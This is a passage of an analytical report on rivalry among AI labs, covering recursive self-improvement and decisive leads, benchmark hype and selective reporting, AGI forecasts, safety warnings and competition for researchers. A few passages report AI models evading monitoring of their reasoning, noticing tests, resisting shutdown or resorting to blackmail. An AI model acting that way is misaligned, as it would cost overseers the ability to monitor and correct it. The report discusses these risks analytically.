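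The example also leaves out several things that could slow the leader down. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. An AI that thinks of twice as many ideas cannot test them all without more chips. Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change much in the world. A leader with two years of extra research may therefore have far less than two years' advantage outside its computers.

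Even a widening gap may not last. If progress eventually levels off, a follower three months behind reaches the same level three months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to do something the follower could not undo, such as taking control of the chip supply or disabling its rivals' systems.

### How far AI already builds AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor, and that such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

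Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because programming is only one part of AI research and engineers with an AI assistant may write code they would not have bothered with before. The figure also comes from a company that sells the assistant. It does show that AI has changed how the work is done, which is the first step in the argument, but it does not show that each improvement leads to a larger one.

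The small gaps in time between labs don't rule out a decisive lead. In the example, the follower stays three months behind while the difference in ability grows enormously. The difference in ability is therefore a better measure. The gap between open and closed models has averaged 8 points since January 2026, about the size of one ordinary upgrade, which is hardly a runaway lead. But the average doesn't show whether the gap has started to grow, and followers that copy from released models would keep it small until a leader stopped releasing them.

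If a leading lab sells its best model, competitors can distil it, and anyone who buys it can use it to write software faster. The lab could protect its lead by keeping the model for its own research, but it would give up the sales. Anthropic, which depends on recent models for most of its revenue, could not hold back its best model for long without another source of money. The need for revenue from each new model may be one of the stronger protections against a decisive lead, and it would weaken if investors became willing to pay for years of research with nothing to sell.

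### What Anthropic tells its investors

According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. This is consistent with the warning that models may become hard to tell apart. If customers see little difference between the leading models, a lab can stand out only by improving faster than its rivals, which it might manage if its AI did the research.

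Anthropic also lists ways the plan could go wrong. A model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the filing, quoted by CBS News. AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warns that its precautions could let less careful rivals improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

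These warnings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and a sentence about what "could" happen is not a forecast. The business plan is more informative, since Anthropic is asking people to invest in it, but a plan to build self-improving AI also appeals to investors. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic wants investors to see self-improvement as the prize, but much weaker evidence that the prize exists.

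The plan is also in tension with a law that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants Congress to pass. The law, which he proposed in November 2026, would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning the kind that needs no human involvement. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the danger of losing comes from rivals who get there first. A law that stopped every lab at the same point would remove that danger, and Anthropic could still use AI heavily in research that people directed.

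### Acting on a prize that may not exist

A lab may race for a decisive lead even if it isn't confident that being first would bring one. Suppose an ordinary lead of a few months is worth 1 to a company and a decisive lead is worth 100. If its leaders think there is a 5% chance that the next lead will be decisive, they should value it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or almost 6. They would then be willing to spend about six times as much on winning as the ordinary market justifies, mostly because of an outcome they consider unlikely.

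The short leads of the past few years are only weak evidence against the view that automating AI research first would bring a lasting advantage. People who hold this view already accept that earlier leads faded, but they expect a lead to last once AI can do research without people. Until someone builds such a system, more short-lived leads would be consistent both with this view and with the view that being first brings no lasting advantage.

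The belief that the first lab to build AGI will gain a decisive lead can also affect labs that don't share it. If one company spends heavily because it expects such a lead, its models improve, and its competitors lose customers unless they spend more too. They would behave much like believers, but for ordinary commercial reasons, so an outsider could not tell from spending alone which labs expected a decisive lead.

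Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem between countries, where the possibility that the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the world may be enough to start an arms race. They add that even a groundless fear of a surprise attack could make governments quicker to strike in a crisis.

A company's strategy may depend on what a few people believe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that gives the company's seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, although a separate trust can choose most of the directors. If the founders think self-improvement will decide the race, shareholders who see an ordinary software business will have trouble outvoting them.

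## Hype: whether rivalry makes labs overstate

Investors, customers and journalists often have to judge an AI model before they can use it, so they rely on what the lab tells them. If one lab announces a breakthrough and another describes similar work modestly, outsiders can't tell whether the second lab is behind or just careful, so it may lose money and customers either way.

Rivalry can produce exaggeration without anyone at a lab lying. Staff choose which tests to run, which settings to use and which results to put first in the announcement, and they can usually defend each choice. Small differences in score also matter because, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a lab that tops the public rankings finds it easier to win customers and sometimes to hire engineers.

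Even a lab with no rivals would want to impress investors, so the effect of rivalry should be easiest to see when a lab compares its model with a competitor's.

### Two scores for one model

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%.

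The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can still see. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules over many moves, so memory matters a lot.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness keeps that reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 96.7% with this other harness even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

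OpenAI had argued for the second approach five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again after every move because the standard harness discarded its reasoning. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT, and any developer can turn them on, so 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in practice. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

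The comparison with other models was less fair. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and mentioned Astra's harness only in a footnote. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same article says that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

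| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public puzzles only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Cleared every level |

Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol with the standard harness, but OpenAI's table makes it look like almost 13 times. If both models had used the two memory settings on the public puzzles, Astra could have scored at most 2.6 times as much, because Sol scored 38.3% with them. OpenAI knew how much the settings helped Sol and could have retested Sol with them.

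The misleading comparison spread quickly. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage printed 99.9% against 7.8% without explaining the difference. OpenAI exaggerated Astra's improvement, but it was large on either harness. The Next Web's earlier article *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* called it "a genuine jump" and said the capability claims were not marketing alone.

The company also introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table further down the same post lists Astra at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of many tests, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Claude models. Astra led on most of the other tests in the post, so OpenAI had some basis for the claim. It also published the figures that count against the claim, but a reader who stopped at the first line would not have seen them.

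### Publishing the best of several results

OpenAI went on changing the numbers after it published the post. Forlini compared archived copies from the day of the launch and the next day:

- Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then went back to 4.2%.
- Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.
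- Sol's score on an internal hacking test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that it did not sell to customers.

Some changes helped competitors, including two Claude models that gained about two points each on a health test. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and has since restored the figures of 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol in its post. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious and described "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions in the test for false statements.

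OpenAI discloses part of this in a note in the launch post, which explains that each score is the best at any level of reasoning effort. In a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at a lower setting that happened to do better. Choosing that result raised the score by only about one point, but the same method can raise scores much more elsewhere.

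Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers.

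If a lab enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. By publishing only that version, the lab moves up the ranking without having built a better model. If the versions differ in quality, the lab can gain more, but part of the gain is real. In the paper's simulation, entering ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests on the scale such rankings normally use. The researchers then entered several versions on the real site and found that this gave an advantage there too, even when the models were identical.

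Private testing is a good example of the effect of rivalry, because a place in a ranking has value only if there are other competitors. If every lab entered ten versions, their scores would all rise and the order would stay much the same, but a lab that entered only one while the others entered ten would drop. Labs therefore have a reason to enter many versions even if they would all prefer a ranking that measured the models properly.

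Meta faced a related accusation in 2025, when critics said it had published results for Llama 4 from an internal version that the public could not download. Meta denied boosting the scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, Forlini reports.

A lab can also have an undisclosed connection to the test itself. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and apparently told Epoch AI, which compiled the problems, to keep this quiet until the day of the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). People who heard about the score needed to know about the funding, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

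### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". The company's biologists had asked it to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists then studied the pattern and tested it in the laboratory.

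Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent application covering them lists him as a co-inventor. Another biologist confirmed that many people in the field knew about the work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

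NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it as part of a new system, and said it knew of no published description. Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year earlier but had not published it. If both are right, Claude found something that no one had published but at least one laboratory already knew.

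It is harder to tell whether Claude did this "on its own". Mestre had used Claude throughout his research and given it drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished work. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken anything. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thinks it more likely that the company's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggested. The scientists gave the agents five known enzymes to start from and did not publish their exact instructions. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. A full record of the instructions and the agents' work would help settle how much the agents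 contributed.

Amodei wrote on social media that Anthropic suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". His wording was cautious, but nobody yet knew what the system did. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement.

The case is weak evidence that rivalry makes labs overstate their results. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had all recently released AI tools for scientists, so Anthropic had competitors to impress. But it was also selling its own research tool and preparing to sell shares to the public. Either of these would have been reason enough to present an early result as favorably as possible, even without competitors.

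### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI are easier to check, as long as they have dates. The AI Now Institute mentions several in its critique of how companies talk about AGI.

| Who | When | Claim | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Leading figures in the industry | November 2024 | AGI in "as little as two years" | Disputed |
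| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | "We know how to build AGI" | No date to check |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | Not due until 2030 |

Musk's forecast clearly failed. In July 2026, seven months after his deadline, Sol scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with its maker's preferred settings. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Musk supported his forecast by saying AI was improving by a factor of ten every year or faster, but the claim means little without a unit of measurement.

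A forecast of "as little as two years" is almost impossible to get wrong, because it gives only the earliest possible date. The two years are now up, and Brockman says AGI is here, but Hassabis disagrees. One missed deadline and several claims that nobody can judge right or wrong are too little evidence to say whether lab leaders are generally too optimistic. They do show that leaving out the date or the definition of AGI makes a claim much harder to prove wrong.

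In March 2025, Hassabis forecast AGI between 2030 and 2035. By October 2026, his range was roughly 2028 to 2029. Competition could have pushed him to sound more urgent, but so could the rapid improvement of the models over that period.

Lab leaders have also been optimistic in private. In 2017, Sutskever told Musk by email that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, without claiming to have built AGI. That Sutskever gave his estimate in private suggests he believed it, but he was also asking Musk to help pay for more chips, so the email was partly a sales pitch.

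### Doubts that proved too strong

A claim can go beyond the available evidence and still turn out to be true. Outsiders who dismissed the labs' claims have also made mistakes.

Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI would still need more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game. About 500 members of the public had played the games to set a human baseline. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra's abilities were more than hype, because ARC Prize designed the test to expose AI's weaknesses and has little reason to flatter OpenAI.

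Models went from less than 2% on FrontierMath to 97.6% on a corrected version of its hardest tier in under two years, so anyone who took the suspicions about o3 as a sign that progress was mostly for show would have been badly wrong. In 2025 the AI Now Institute listed FrontierMath among "grandiosely named tests" that measured only a narrow ability to answer closed questions, and it may still be right about what the test measures.

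The labs also publish unflattering results. In Astra's launch post, OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked it to evade monitoring. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that no system could yet develop its own successor, although claiming otherwise would have excited investors. If rivalry made labs exaggerate everything, we would not expect either statement. Both fit better with the view that labs choose what to emphasise but still care whether people trust them.

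### Warnings of danger

Critics such as the AI Now Institute think the labs' warnings of catastrophe also promote AI by making it look all-powerful. The website The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, because it set the company apart from its competitors as the careful lab.

OpenAI used one test result as both an advertisement and a warning in its launch post for Astra. In the opening paragraph, it boasted of a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Further down, it used the same result to explain why Astra needed stronger safeguards. The warning also advertised the model, but it is more believable because OpenAI gave up sales by making the public version refuse advanced hacking tasks, including some that security professionals would pay for.

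Anthropic's defenders can also point to setbacks, though warnings didn't cause most of them. The company lost much of its work for the US Department of War, which said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. Fortune (2026) traces the break to a dispute over military use of Claude. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also suspended some hacking tests and delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. These decisions show that Anthropic accepts some losses and delays for the sake of its principles or security, but they don't show that talking about extinction has harmed it.

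During a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who believed that might be expected to spend more on safety, but the share of compute probably understates the effort, because much safety research depends more on people's time than on chips.

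The warnings also came before the products. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It had nothing to sell yet, but it did need donors and researchers.

### What Anthropic tells the public and its investors

A company that sells shares can be sued for misleading investors, so its prospectus can be used to check its other claims. In September 2026, before Anthropic or OpenAI had published a prospectus, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the companies' lawyers would handle a risk such as the end of civilisation.

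According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This covered severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems as well as threats to human survival. A year later his colleague Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* also quotes Samuel Marks, another colleague, who said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going.

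In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the same danger in cooler language, saying that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. The passages quoted by CBS News and in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* give no probabilities. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

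The risk section took up about 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, in a draft that reporters saw in September, and it fills 93 of 335 pages in the public version. SpaceX had used about 14% of its own prospectus for risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But since nobody could sue after human extinction, legal caution explains the sentence about that risk less well than it explains the pages on hackers and lawsuits.

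The risk of extinction also gives investors little reason to choose other shares over Anthropic's, because extinction would make all shares worthless. Smaller failures are more relevant to that choice. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing. Investors were discussing a value of $2 trillion in September, but the expected price on the day of the listing implied little more than half of that. The warnings may have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic's growth had also slowed since September.

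Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the risk of extinction. If the company's public warnings of extinction were mainly meant to advertise its power, a document for investors would be an obvious place to stress them. Their absence of emphasis there is some evidence that the warnings are sincere, though Anthropic didn't need them to sound powerful. In the same prospectus, it argues that AI could change the economy more deeply than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. It also admits that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and this admission has no obvious value as advertising.

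### Rivalry, money or belief

Rivalry best explains the claims in which labs compare themselves with one another. Labs would have no use for private versions on Chatbot Arena without competitors to outrank, and OpenAI's table for ARC-AGI-3 was misleading mainly because it made other models look worse. OpenAI's staff may not have intended this, but wanting to beat a competitor gives people a reason to question disappointing results more than pleasing ones.

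The need for money is a more likely cause of bold forecasts than rivalry. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had much the same rivals in 2024 and 2025. Musk and Altman, who were raising money from outside investors, made the boldest claims, while Hassabis, whose lab Alphabet funds, expected AGI to take the longest. Three people are far too few to settle the question, and they may have believed different things. A better test would compare the same leaders' forecasts just before they raised money with their forecasts at other times and with their private messages.

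By March 2025, investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at $30 billion, though he had founded it only the year before and it had no product on the market. They were betting on his reputation and on a future system. If they feared that another lab would build such a system first, rivalry may have raised the price they were willing to pay.

Competition can also restrain hype. Customers can try two models side by side and may leave a company that disappoints them. After Anthropic's announcement, Mestre began moving his research from Claude to competing models. A monopolist would face fewer comparisons and could more easily choose its own tests. Tighter rules would also help. ARC Prize labels each harness on its ranking, and Chen suggests that labs say what changed whenever they revise a score.

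These checks work only once people outside the lab can use the model. Customers can discover within days that a released model is worse than its maker claimed, but they can't test a model the lab keeps to itself or a forecast about one it hasn't built yet.

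## How labs compete for researchers

A lab can't stop the people who built its best model from taking jobs elsewhere, even if it keeps the model itself secret. They can't legally take code or documents, but they take what they have learned about training large models. Labs pay the most for researchers who have overseen the training of large general-purpose models, according to Fortune (2025).

Few people have experience with the largest training runs, because only a handful of companies can afford them. These runs can go wrong in ways that small experiments don't reveal, and someone who has seen it happen may spot the trouble early. Much of this judgement is unwritten. Labs are also publishing less, which leaves newcomers with fewer papers to learn from and makes experienced people even more valuable.

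Spending on chips has a similar effect. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A researcher whose decisions made that spending 1% more productive would have been worth about $90 million to the company in six months. Competition explains top researchers' pay better than it explains why labs want them. A lab with no rivals would gain just as much from such a researcher but could pay far less, because the researcher would have nowhere else to do the same work.

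### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with OpenAI and Google by hiring their staff. Mark Zuckerberg called researchers himself. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune (2025) that several researchers had described offers of at least $2 million a year. One AI researcher thought that figure was probably low for specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

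The larger figures are less certain. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*). Each bonus would be almost six times the $17.1 million median pay of chief executives at S&P companies in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). Zuckerberg said that many of the reported details were inaccurate but that it was "a very hot market" (AI News).

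Altman and Meta each had an interest in their own version. Altman's made Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal, while Meta had reason to keep its other researchers from expecting $100 million.

The best-documented large pay package went to Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on. Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay him $200 million over several years, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. At Apple, only the chief executive, Tim Cook, could earn that much. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts Meta's largest offers at up to $300 million over four years. Some of the money replaced shares that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employers, so they gained less than the full amount.

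Most of Meta's researchers earned far less than this. Its research scientists had salaries of $305,000 to $581,000, according to Fortune (2025), and stock and bonuses could bring their total pay to two or three times that. Even three times the top salary is less than $2 million.

OpenAI raised pay after losing people to Meta, and other labs hired from Meta and from one another. The number of experienced researchers hardly changes over a few months, so in that time this competition mostly moves them between labs and raises their pay. Over several years, high pay may draw more people into the field.

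### Shares that make it expensive to leave

Anthropic's prospectus gives firmer figures than the reports about Meta. At the end of June 2026, the shares covered by outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than holders would have to pay for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Holders could already exercise about half of these options by value. The other $48.1 billion still depended on conditions, which at most companies include staying in the job.

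Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the options that holders could not yet exercise would average about $9 million per employee. The average is a poor guide to what any one person holds, because early recruits probably hold much more than the rest. More than four in five of the 5,300 joined after the end of 2024, when Anthropic had about 940 employees. Anthropic expects to record another $23.7 billion in expense for restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares over time.

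A researcher who would lose millions by resigning may stay even if a competitor's work looks more interesting. Anthropic may therefore find it harder to keep people as they gain the right to sell their shares. Under the filing's terms, certain employees may transfer up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company releases its results for 2026.

Anthropic warns investors that it may fail to keep key staff, Boston 25 News reports. The company also counts damage to Dario Amodei's reputation as a business risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

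### Chips as a recruiting tool

Researchers also choose employers by how much computing power they will get for their own experiments. Zuckerberg said that recruits to other parts of Meta used to ask how large their role would be, whereas AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", according to Windows Central. He said having the most compute per researcher helped Meta both do the work and attract the best people.

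Part of what a lab spends on chips is therefore a recruiting cost. When a rival buys more chips, a lab's own researchers may start to feel short of compute, which can put pressure on the lab even if the rival's models don't improve. But a lab's total number of chips matters less to a recruit than how the lab divides them. A lab with 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers can offer each researcher 100 chips, while a lab with 50,000 chips and 250 researchers can offer 200.

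Google has plenty of chips, but its computing resources have become so valuable that its own AI researchers have to wait in line for them, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Google has also made deals to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta, two of the companies that hire its researchers.

Start-ups have more trouble competing on compute. In January 2026 several people left Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggests that access to compute may have been a significant factor, but a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff thought money mattered more and spoke of "insane packages". The same person suggested that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike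 seeing founding staff leave. This is one outsider's guess, but if it is right, a lab can gain from hiring someone it barely needs because the hire hurts a rival.

### The appeal of the mission

Anthropic's founders tell investors that their commitment to developing AI responsibly is a competitive advantage that helps them attract talented people, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They also point out that all seven of them are still at the company, while most of OpenAI's original founders have left.

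Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. This makes the reasons they give weaker evidence of why they joined, since recruits who have just accepted valuable shares may talk about safety, as he asked, and leave out the shares.

People can also leave a lab if they stop believing in its mission. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic over its part in the race. According to newmoney, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competitive pressure, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and weaken its culture. After the listing, employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares. Anthropic says these shares have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters.

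The hope of being the first to build AGI also attracts researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that competition for top researchers has intensified because many developers believe AGI is near. A researcher who believes this may not want to spend the next two years at a lab that seems to be losing. Labs therefore have a reason to sound as though they are winning, even when they have no new product to sell.

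### Whether closing up drives researchers away

Publishing gives researchers a reputation that they can take to their next job, so a lab that forbids it might have to pay them more. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever defended openness at OpenAI partly because it helped with recruitment.

Google DeepMind introduced tougher reviews and a six-month delay for some papers. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, says that DeepMind's hiring got worse as its publication rules tightened (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The number of researchers and engineers DeepMind hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

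Over the same period, DeepMind also turned much of its effort towards improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer, complaining about the work rather than about papers, told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Five current and former employees gave further reasons for the departures, including cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

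Where people went is also evidence against publishing as the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Nolan's article, 14% joined OpenAI, which would not even disclose the size of its latest model. Someone who left mainly to publish would be unlikely to go there.

The wish for freer research better explains why some people started companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Hurd says that unusually many of DeepMind's more research-minded staff have started companies and taken friends with them.

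A lab that stops publishing its research while its competitors continue gives its researchers an obvious reason to leave. Once all the leading labs have stopped, researchers who want to publish have fewer places to go, so each lab can keep its secrets with less risk of losing them.

A lab's success can make its staff targets for rival recruiters. In July 2025, right after the results came out showing that a Gemini model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Meta hired three engineers who had worked on the model, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). A paper's author list also helps recruiters identify researchers, so a lab may want to publish less even when the paper contains nothing worth copying.

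### Non-competes and lawsuits

A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a company from working for its competitors for a set time. California bans such clauses, but British courts enforce them if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest. DeepMind, based in London, can therefore use non-compete clauses, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do in San Francisco.

In 2025, former employees told Business Insider that DeepMind often imposed six-month noncompetes on people working on projects such as Gemini and year-long ones on senior researchers, according to TechSpot. Some received full pay while they waited, an arrangement known as garden leave. Google called its terms standard market practice, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

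Much of what a researcher knows can go out of date during a one-year noncompete. Anthropic thought many other companies might match its Mythos models within a year, so a researcher who waited that long to join a competitor might have few secrets left to share. They would keep their general judgement about how to train models, but the wait might lose them their next job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former DeepMind employee asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

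These clauses may also put off people who are deciding whether to join. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, Nolan reports. Nobody knows how much of that fall the clauses caused, or how many more people would have left without them.

American labs can sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the chatbot Grok, when they moved. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case in February 2026. She found no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged theft or that the former employees had used stolen secrets there, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

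xAI tried again with a claim about one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that he disclosed any trade secrets in it or that OpenAI had induced him to take them. She dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file the same claims again, and said it would be "futile" to continue, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

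The rulings suggest that a lab can hire a rival's engineers with little legal risk if it doesn't ask for or use the rival's files. A lawsuit may still frighten employees, who have less money for lawyers than OpenAI does.

### Where people go

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers and executives, and it may have missed people who leave little trace online.

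| Lab | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of DeepMind's recent leavers who joined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | Does not apply |

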